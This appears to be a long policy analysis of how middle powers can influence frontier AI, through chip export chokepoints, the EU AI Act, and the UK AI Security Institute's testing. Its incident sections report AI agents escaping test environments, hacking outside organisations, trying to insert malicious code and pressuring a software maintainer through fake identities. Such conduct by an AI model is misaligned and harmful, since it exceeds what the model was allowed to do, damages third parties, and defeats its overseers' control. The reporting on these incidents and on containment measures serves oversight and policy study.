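While Sjoerdsma was in Washington in June to lobby against the bill, he also signed up to Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The EU, Germany and Greece joined the same week, according to EFE's *UE, Alemania y Países Bajos se suman a iniciativa de EE.UU* (2026), and the initiative grew to 24 signatories.

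Pax Silica covers energy, minerals, manufacturing and AI models, and according to The Economist it could help members agree on common export controls for EUV technology. The European Commission says the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding, according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. The article also reports that French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

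The declaration leaves the Netherlands legally free to refuse an export licence, but having just promised to secure its partners' supply chains, it would find an embargo on Taiwan or South Korea awkward to explain. Washington also wanted the Netherlands to join, which gave it a chance to ask for something in return. Joining didn't protect ASML from the MATCH Act, which kept moving through Congress. Membership could still help if it gives European officials regular meetings where they can raise safety tests or ask for notice of American restrictions.

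### Chinese retaliation and the Nexperia dispute

China can also retaliate quickly, as it did in a dispute over much simpler chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes chips that often cost only a few cents, and carmakers use hundreds of them in each vehicle. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia to stop it from moving operations to China. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, where the company packaged most of its chips. This severely disrupted European and Japanese carmakers, according to The Economist.

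China began allowing some exports again in November 2025, after talks with the United States and Europe, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month. The dispute continued in court. A Chinese court froze more than €270 million of Nexperia's assets (IO+, *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings*, 2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants over an alleged rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). In mid-November 2026, an Amsterdam court placed new restrictions on Wingtech (Yicai Global, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026).

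The case shows that the Dutch government will sometimes act even when retaliation is likely, which should raise p a little. It also shows that the other side can harm an industry that had no part in the dispute. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, far sooner than an EUV embargo would affect an AI developer.

China would have little reason to punish an embargo aimed at American AI. But it would retaliate if the Netherlands went along with American controls, and it recently gave itself the power to penalise foreign companies that comply with them. The Netherlands therefore has to save some of its bargaining power for Beijing, whatever it wants from Washington.

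### The holds of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's position is the closest to the Dutch one. Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that coat wafers before an EUV exposure, and Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid in that coating. Photoresist spoils within months, so factories can't build up large stocks, and a ban on it would work much faster than a ban on new machines. But Japan relies on American protection, and the MATCH Act threatens its toolmakers too.

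Japan has tried something similar on a smaller scale. In July 2019, during a dispute over forced labour in the Second World War, it tightened exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. South Korean factories kept running. They found other sources, including a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium, and their government paid for domestic substitutes, so the controls mainly made South Korea less dependent on Japan. Japan lifted them in 2023, after a new South Korean president had proposed a settlement.

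South Korea could target AI more precisely by withholding high-bandwidth memory than Europe could by withholding ASML's machines, because nearly all of that memory goes into accelerators. SK Hynix and Samsung have 83% of the market, and Nvidia would notice a missing shipment within weeks. The rest comes mainly from Micron, an American company that is expanding, so South Korea's hold may weaken. The United States also has leverage over South Korea, which hosts American troops and uses American machines in its factories.

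Taiwan could do the most damage in the shortest time, through TSMC, but it is the least free to try because it relies on American defence. The countries that could stop frontier AI fastest are generally those that would lose the most from a quarrel with Washington.

### Trading chips for access

Most people who want middle powers to use these positions mainly want access to AI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, lays out four scenarios based on how fast the frontier advances and how large the gap is between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open models. The scenarios are called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

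In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Developers have learned to stop rivals from copying their models, and the United States is able to keep the best ones at home and has reason to do so. Some middle powers' best chance of keeping access would then be to hold a place in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Winter-Levy considers such chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most.

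This is a good argument for investing in ASML, and in photoresist, memory and packaging. It holds even without an explicit threat, since a government may treat a supplier well because it expects to need that supplier. But ASML's position gave Europe no visible protection in June, when Washington cut off foreign users without consulting allies. Mutual dependence may have more effect in a longer dispute, after both sides have had time to assess their losses.

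Forethought, the research group whose bargain with Washington appeared earlier, goes further and argues that if Washington refuses middle powers access, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. It admits that governments are far from considering this now, but expects attitudes to change as AI becomes more powerful. At a later stage, allies would demand kill switches on American data centres, so that the United States couldn't take their chips and then break its promise.

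A threat to supply China frightens Washington more than a threat of a simple embargo, because the sales would help America's main rival. Carrying it out would also cost ASML less, since the company would gain a customer. But ASML can't build EUV machines for China without the light source made in San Diego, and the MATCH Act is meant to block sales of even the older machines.

The threat has a worse problem as a way to get safety rules. Carrying it out would give a second group of developers many more advanced chips, which would probably intensify the race between the United States and China. A government that wanted slower and more careful development would have to threaten to make it faster and less careful.

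Forethought also proposes demands that concern safety. It argues that if the United States seemed to be heading for total dominance, middle powers should first demand that it pause or slow AI development. Because Washington might refuse, and a pause would only buy time, Forethought also wants developers to train any future superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to refuse to help the United States or China crush other countries. It acknowledges that this would be very hard to check, because a government might retrain the system or build a new one. It argues that middle powers should push for this early, since their leverage will shrink as the American lead grows.

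### A coalition against superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, want to use the same leverage to stop superintelligence altogether. They propose a treaty among middle powers that could start without the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. If a country carried on with dangerous research, the penalties would rise from tighter controls to sanctions, then to full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. Each step would take effect automatically when a country crossed a threshold known in advance, and all members would act together.

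The plan has strengths. Automatic penalties would make the threat more credible, because no minister would have to decide to impose them when the time came. Joint action would stop the US government from dealing with each government separately. The pressure would also be proportionate to what the plan demands, if its supporters are right that superintelligence could kill everyone.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Canada together have more than a quarter of world GDP but only about 9% of the population, so they would need India, or several countries the size of Brazil and Indonesia. The thresholds also don't measure control over chips, so India, Britain, Brazil and an EU without the Netherlands could bring the treaty into force with no EUV machines to withhold.

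In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises the proposal's honesty about how much pressure it would take to change American development, but considers it impossible to sell. He points out that it has no "off-ramps", so members couldn't back down part of the way. Any member that defected would also be well rewarded, because Washington could offer it frontier models, chips and protection while the others suffered the retaliation.

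Defection would weaken some chokepoints more than others. If Japan left the coalition, it still couldn't replace ASML's EUV machines, so a Dutch embargo would remain effective. If South Korea withheld memory, Micron could expand its plants in Japan and Taiwan, so the embargo would also need those governments' cooperation. In both cases, countries would be strongly tempted to leave, especially if offered a good price.

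Leicht accepts that countries with important places in the chip supply chain have "real leverage" over AI development, but calls using it "economically suicidal". He thinks they might do it anyway if AI did them enough harm and they felt they had nothing left to lose. He is probably right about today's governments, whose voters haven't suffered a disaster bad enough to make such losses acceptable. After a serious AI accident, the threat could become much more believable, although an embargo would still take months to affect a developer.

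Before then, the Netherlands could more plausibly offer its cooperation than threaten an embargo. Washington wants Dutch controls on China to match its own and to be enforced. In return, the Dutch could ask for advance notice of another model cut-off, or for European institutes to test American models before release. Either would be a much smaller concession for Washington than a delay to its best models. So far, Dutch ministers have used their influence to protect ASML's sales in China, and if the MATCH Act passes this month, they will have less influence to use for anything else.

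## How far does regulation reach without chips?

The EU can put pressure on American developers by setting conditions for selling AI in Europe, without withholding any machines. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever its headquarters or chips are. Such rules can also change what the company does elsewhere, which is known as the Brussels effect.

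The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in 2012 and set out its conditions in a 2020 book of the same name. A regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical to run separate versions for different markets. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung add that the cost of a separate version depends on how early the versions have to split. A company can add a notice to its European product in the last week before release, but if a rule affects training, the company may need to train two models.

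A developer facing a new European rule will stay in Europe if its profits there exceed the cost of following the rule there. A developer that stays will follow the rule worldwide only if that costs less than running a separate European version.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer earns $3 billion a year in Europe and that a separate version for Europe would cost $500 million. If a rule costs $100 million to follow in Europe and $300 million elsewhere, the developer will follow it worldwide, because that costs less than making a separate version. A rule that delays every release by six months might cost $10 billion elsewhere, so the developer would pay for the separate version and delay only its European releases.

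### What the act requires of the largest models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the earlier estimates, a final training run of that size costs about $14 million, and a frontier model of late 2026 needs about 350 times as much compute. The threshold therefore covers many models well behind the frontier.

A training-compute threshold can miss dangerous models. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm briefing written after enforcement began in August, gives the example of a small "student" model that learns many of a larger model's abilities. The compute used to train the larger model doesn't count towards the student's total. The European Commission can still designate such a model individually.

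The developer of a model with systemic risk has four main duties, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces from the act:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
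- protect the model, and the machines that hold it, from attackers

A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Its safety chapter requires developers to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. Before release, a developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must normally let outside evaluators test the model too. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and has up to 15 days for some other harms. But the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, so the code mostly lets a regulator question a company's own safety policy.

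Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer. A company that refuses still has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them another way. The code states that even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

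### The Commission's powers since August 2026

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and request safety measures. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

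Sources disagree about whether the EU can take a model off the market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that it can, but Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex (2026) that the EU can go no further than fines.

The wording of the act supports something in between. *Article 93* lets the European Commission "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a company that ignores the request. A company could pay the fine and keep selling, though many European businesses would hesitate to buy from a supplier openly defying the regulator. An open-weight model would stay on the internet whatever the Commission requested.

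The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves the AI Office's formal powers for cases where dialogues are not enough. This is sensible for a new regulator that needs the developers' knowledge, but it gives developers little reason to expect a large fine.

### Does Europe meet the conditions?

Europe easily meets the market-size condition. The EU has about 450 million people and roughly a sixth of the world economy, and no frontier developer has left because of the act.

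Yet the Commission can't threaten a developer with the full value of that market. A developer that earns 20% of its revenue in Europe would lose that 20% every year if it left, while the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue. If the developer sees a one in four chance of the maximum fine, its expected loss is 0.75% of revenue, so the fine alone gives it reason to comply only if compliance costs less than that. Repeated fines and lost customers would raise that figure, but probably not enough to make a developer hold back its best model for six months.

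A request to withdraw a model would put more at stake, but Europeans would also lose the model. European governments spent part of June asking Washington to restore their access to Anthropic's Fable 5. They would find it awkward to remove a similar model themselves a few months later, unless it had done obvious harm.

The EU is weaker in enforcement capacity than in market size. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety before the new powers began. These 40 people have to follow every large developer in the world. They have help from a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and a secure channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies, all described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The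 whistleblowers may matter most, since a small office can't find out by itself what a developer has left out of a report.

People disagree most about the cost of a separate European version. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that developers can separate AI compliance by market more easily than data protection. To follow the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed data, and had no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more documents. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so a company that signs will follow them worldwide rather than customise its model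 for each market.

How far EU rules reach beyond Europe depends on the duty they impose. A developer can send a risk report to the AI Office without showing it to anyone outside Europe. A safeguard trained into a model is much harder to confine to one region, and Slaughter and May point out that running different models in different regions often takes too much compute to be practical. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for cheap changes to the model, and much weaker for disclosure and delays.

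### What developers have changed

Text watermarks are the clearest case so far of regulation reaching beyond its own region. When a language model chooses between equally good words, it normally picks one using a random number. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can calculate how likely it is that the model wrote a long passage. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that the company is adding the watermark to comply with the AI Act, and that it is doing so worldwide because it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region".

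Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* shows that the watermark also covers older models and copies of Claude sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This is almost exactly the Brussels effect Bradford describes. An American company changed its product for every customer because of a European law, despite loud complaints from many developers.

Other laws may have contributed. A very similar California act took effect on the same day, according to CREATe, a British copyright research centre, but it covers images, video and audio, not text, so it doesn't explain the text watermark. Developers have also responded differently to the European rule. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI focused its marking efforts mainly on images and audio.

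The watermark is a small burden for Anthropic, and the company says it will keep looking at other approaches, so it may one day limit the watermark to Europe. The rule is also meant to help people recognise AI-written text and has little to do with the dangers of frontier models. It comes from the act's transparency provisions, which have their own code of practice.

There is less evidence that regulation has changed frontier safety, because the companies had already done much of what the Code of Practice requires. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, more than a year before the code appeared. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code listed it as a risk. The code may have prompted that change, but the company may have had other reasons. OpenAI had dropped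 persuasion from the risks its framework tracked in April 2025, so the code at least obliges it to examine a risk it had chosen to handle outside that framework.

The Commission says its dialogues with developers aim to improve how the companies assess and reduce risks. It has not published examples, and the reports it receives are largely confidential, so outsiders can't tell what the dialogues have achieved.

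The approaching powers may have helped the EU get access to models. In spring 2026 Anthropic was reluctant to give European institutions access to its Mythos model. A Commission spokesman warned that from August the Commission would ensure it received access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI had just offered access to one of its own models. Anthropic agreed to give access in June, two months before the powers began. It was inviting many other organisations at the time, so it might have invited Europe anyway.

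Some AI products have reached Europe late. OpenAI opened its video generator Sora to EU users in early 2025, almost three months after its American launch. Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU in 2024, and Apple delayed its AI features. But these delays came before the duties for general-purpose models applied, and companies that gave a reason mostly blamed data protection or competition law. Slaughter and May expect the AI Act to delay or keep out some features too.

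### The overlap with California

Developers would also have to do some of this under American law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and most frontier developers have their headquarters in the state.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for companies earning over $500 million a year |
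| Safety policy | Goes to the AI Office | The largest developers must publish it |
| Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days to report, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Use inside the company | Disputed | Covered |
| Testing by the regulator | Allowed | Not included |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

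The two laws overlap most in what a company has to write down, but they differ in what happens if it writes something false or does nothing about a danger. SB 53's $1 million penalty is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, and California can't demand access to the model to check for itself. But SB 53 gives the public more to read, and it clearly covers models that a company uses only internally.

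The two laws also share some gaps. Gomez and colleagues (2026), whose comparison Schwab and colleagues summarise, found that neither law requires developers to report near misses. Neither has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report.

### The first enforcement test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped a test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. By 31 July the European Commission was in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). At the start of September it emerged that OpenAI's models had also targeted a German website.

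The Commission's first formal step went beyond these cases, with information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world, according to MLex. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests as a whole covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on models that escape control.

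Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the decision could slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It wants to know, among other things, whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU.

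An investigation would take a long time to lead to a fine. The Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can later reduce or cancel the fine. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took almost two years to fine the social network X. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a decision on the summer's incidents could concern models that nobody uses any more.

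The Commission could still set a useful precedent. If it decides that the AI Act requires developers to secure their test environments, every developer that sells in Europe will have a reason to do so. Better containment is less burdensome than delaying a release, and developers are unlikely to build a secure test environment for Europe and an insecure one for everyone else. The Brussels effect should therefore work well for this kind of demand, provided the act applies to testing at all.

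### Models that never reach the market

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, but it can still apply to testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI intended its test to be contained, however, and lawyers disagree about how the act applies when a model turns a contained test into a real-world one.

The Commission told MLex that internal use might itself count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Its earlier guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gives some support for counting internal use. Under that guidance, a model is on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

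Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deception, argues in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) that the act applies once a developer starts using a model for its own work. The main exception is a model that the developer built and uses only for scientific research. Most internal models wouldn't qualify, because a company that uses a model to write code for its next product is doing product development.

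Apollo accepts that the question is open, and there are good arguments against its reading. For general-purpose models, the clause that defines the act's scope mentions only "placing on the market", not putting into service. The guidance on internal use relies on a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, and recitals are not binding by themselves. Apollo's readings also depend on someone using the model or its output in the EU, or making it available there. A developer could let only its staff in San Francisco use a model and keep it from its European offices.

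Developers must assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc reports that the summer's incidents could therefore count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would be stronger if the company later sold the same model in Europe, and weak if it never released the model.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, thinks the Commission's case-by-case approach leaves too much uncertainty. If the exemption turns out to be broad, he wants to change the law, because he argues that the danger begins when the technology exists, not when a company sells it. His point is difficult to answer, since a developer could use its most capable model to speed up its own research for months without releasing a product that Europe could restrict.

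A new law wouldn't fully solve the problem, because market power works only on companies that want to sell something. The EU could make access to its market depend on how a developer treats its internal models, but it would have to find out what those models were doing in another country. European data centres wouldn't help, because the developer could run its internal models elsewhere.

### Tariffs and the Digital Omnibus

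The American government can make enforcement expensive for Europe. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke the same response. Tariffs would hit European carmakers and other exporters that have nothing to do with AI, and those companies would then press their governments to restrain the Commission. But the Commission did fine Google, so pressure from Washington doesn't always stop it.

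European businesses and governments have also asked for lighter rules. The result was the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, to December 2027. The new date is August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make fake nude images of real people or child sexual abuse material.

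The Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them. The Commission's consolidated text marks every passage the Omnibus amended, and none are in the articles on requested measures and fines. The annotated *Article 55* also shows no change to the four duties for models with systemic risk. The Omnibus is therefore evidence that Europe is abandoning much of the AI Act, but not the part that matters most for frontier safety.

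That part may have survived because it burdens few European companies. France and Germany resisted it in 2023 to protect their own developers, but most of the companies with the heaviest duties are American. This makes the rules easier to defend in Brussels, but it also helps Washington attack them as discrimination.

### Leicht's case against governing from abroad

Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to regulate how American companies develop AI. He argues that the EU won't be able to enforce its safety rules once they become burdensome, because a frontier developer can ask the American government for help and use its own economic weight. He doesn't object to the content of the rules, and calls the code's safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool".

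Leicht argues more broadly that a regulator can most easily influence foreign companies when its rules attract little political attention. Officials agree on technical rules, companies build compliance departments, and by the time politicians notice, undoing the rules is harder than keeping them. He thinks the GDPR may have succeeded this way. But each further attempt meets resistance earlier, and AI is now a major political issue on both sides of the Atlantic. He doubts that even a Democratic administration would encourage Europe to regulate American AI companies.

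He also thinks the attempt does harm. Opponents of AI safety in the United States can dismiss it as a European idea, and a middle power that uses its bargaining power to promote global safety has less left for its own interests. He would rather see these countries prepare for AI-enabled crime and economic disruption. He doubts the EU's rules add much to SB 53 for the effort they took.

Leicht has the stronger case so far on expensive rules, because the EU has never made a frontier developer accept an expensive safety measure. The best reply to him is that some rules still work when the public is paying attention. Anthropic adopted its watermark worldwide in August 2026, when AI was already a major political issue and many of its own users objected. But the watermark was cheap, so it doesn't test his prediction about expensive rules.

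His comparison with SB 53 is less convincing. The European law allows much larger fines and lets the regulator test models. It also doesn't depend on American politics. If Congress overrode California's law with a weaker federal one, developers would still have to report to EU regulators to sell in Europe. The European law is therefore worth having even if it adds little while SB 53 is in force.

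Developers may also resist less than he expects. Slaughter and May quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. A company that says this in Washington can't easily tell the EU that testing is unreasonable, but it could prefer an American tester. Slaughter and May see a risk that Europe's rules will be "downstream" of testing arrangements that other governments control.

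Leicht wrote before the Commission's powers took effect, so the planned investigations will be the first good test of his prediction. If the Commission makes both companies change how they contain their models and keeps to its decision under a threat of tariffs, he will have been too pessimistic. If it settles for promises the companies had already announced, that would support his prediction.

He thinks middle powers might influence AI development again, but only if they became strong enough economically and strategically. On his view, a country has to become strong before it can regulate, and the AI Act can't substitute for that strength.

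### Rules in twenty middle powers

The EU is unusual in having binding rules for the developers themselves. Schwab and colleagues looked for such rules in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya. They counted the EU among the 20. They read laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills published by 30 July 2026 and recorded each provision on four subjects: systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the monitoring of breaches, and the reporting of serious incidents.

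Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these subjects, so most middle powers have noticed the same problems. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Three quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI, and their duties fell mostly on organisations that use AI rather than those that build the models. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

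Prohibitions showed a similar pattern, with bans on particular uses of AI nearly four times as common as bans on particular capabilities. A country can enforce a ban on a harmful use against people in its territory, but usually only after they have tried it. A ban on a dangerous capability would require someone to test the model first, and almost none of the evaluation bodies in the study had the power to act on what they found.

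The study counts what governments have written down and doesn't measure whether companies comply. It leaves out companies' voluntary commitments, as well as defence and national security, where some of the most important arrangements may be secret. It is also still a working paper. Even so, these limits are not enough to explain the lack of binding duties outside the EU.

These findings give Leicht some support, because most middle powers already regulate the use of AI more than its development, as he recommends. They also show how little the EU's rules for developers have spread to other countries' laws. By July, even South Korea, whose AI Basic Act follows the European model, and Brazil, which is considering a similar law, had not matched the EU's evaluation duty.

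Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of these gaps without waiting for an international agreement. A small country could require the risk report that a developer already prepares for Brussels. If the developer may send the same document, complying would take almost no extra work, and the country would learn about a model's dangers without having a large market or any chips. It would gain little by inventing its own test for frontier models instead, since a developer could ignore the test or leave.

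## Can testing and diplomacy shape safety norms?

The leading American companies have mostly cooperated with Britain's tests, though a developer could ignore a test that a small country invented. Britain makes no advanced AI chips and has only about 3% of the world economy, so it can't credibly threaten a developer with an embargo or a closed market. It offers developers skilled testers who look for dangerous faults before criminals or hostile governments find them.

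### How the AI Security Institute works

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023 inside what is now its science and technology department. The institute does research and has no regulatory powers. It says it has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and leaders who have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. It also has priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol.

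Companies give the AI Security Institute early access to their models voluntarily. The memoranda Britain signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025 are not legally binding. A developer typically lets the institute use an unfinished model for a few days or weeks. For hacking tests, the developer often switches off the safeguards so that testers can measure what the model could do for someone who got round them. The institute has also tested an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 for signs that it would misbehave given the chance. The developer can use the findings to fix faults, but it alone decides whether to release the model.

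*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute "highly effective". It credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and notes that safety organisations around the world use its testing software. That count comes from the annual report of the institute's own department, and outsiders can't tell how serious most of the vulnerabilities were. Two cases from 2026 are easier to follow.

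### The July 2026 incident

In late July, the AI Security Institute was comparing seven models on simulated hacking exercises. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

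The institute accepted part of the blame. Its staff had deliberately left internet access open, nobody was monitoring the runs live, and faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible to solve legitimately. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The institute could not say how far Mythos 5 believed it was in a fictional test.

Anthropic did not dispute the findings. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the company first said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing AI agents safely. On 31 August, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing the incident in depth, along with others from its own testing. In September, it said it also planned to study the records of the British tests to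 assess how far the model had departed from its intended behaviour.

The institute said it was checking its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. It warned that it had seen only a few such events, under very specific conditions, and could not yet tell how likely they were elsewhere.

The clearest effect was on the institute's own testing. It now requires a reason for giving a model internet access and is adding live monitoring. Other testers will probably copy these precautions, which are inexpensive and protect them from embarrassment. The findings came too late to affect the release of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched seven weeks earlier.

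### The December 2026 report on OpenAI's models

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, it gave the model its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical". The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards for models with that rating during development as well as before release.

The AI Security Institute had tested an early version of the model from 10 to 13 November on its hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, both models broke into the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

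Customers and other governments therefore no longer have to rely on OpenAI alone for the rating, and OpenAI would find it harder to lower the rating quietly. The institute tested the model before the launch, so early results may have influenced OpenAI's decision. But OpenAI had already given its own model the most serious rating, and the institute agreed. If the institute had found a "Critical" model that OpenAI considered safe, it could have published its findings but not stopped the release.

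The report was also useful to people who defend computer networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to immediately reassess their resilience. A government that learns early what attackers may soon be able to do can warn its hospitals and banks, whatever the developer decides.

### Who can end the institute's access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute can't compel companies to share their models, and they think its way of working is under threat. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, without British pre-release tests, according to the Financial Times, and no British law prevented it from doing so.

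A tester that depends on goodwill could also be more cautious about what it publishes, since it might lose access to the next model after a harsh report. The institute disclosed the July incident within about a week of discovering it, which counts against this worry. Still, outsiders would have trouble noticing if it softened a less dramatic finding.

The American government can end the institute's access too. During the June ban, the government announced no exception for the institute, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, so the institute probably lost access. It had access to Mythos 5 by 25 July, when the model first acted outside the exercise.

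The US government is also becoming a rival tester. Shortly before the June order, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let American agencies test models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Companies had reportedly lobbied against an earlier version with a longer testing period. Developers short of time may prioritize their own government's tests, although a British test could still reassure foreign customers who don't trust an American one.

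Britain could make early access a condition of selling AI there. That would help with reluctant companies that want British customers, but a developer under a US government order would still have to obey it.

### How much compute does an evaluator need?

A single test can be cheap. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on the hardest network cost $168 in model usage, so all 12 runs cost roughly $2,000. But in July the institute warned that cheap tests may understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

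Suppose an evaluator tests 20 models a year, gives each one 100 exercises as demanding as this one, and runs every exercise 12 times:

20 models × 100 exercises × 12 runs × $168 ≈ $4 million a year

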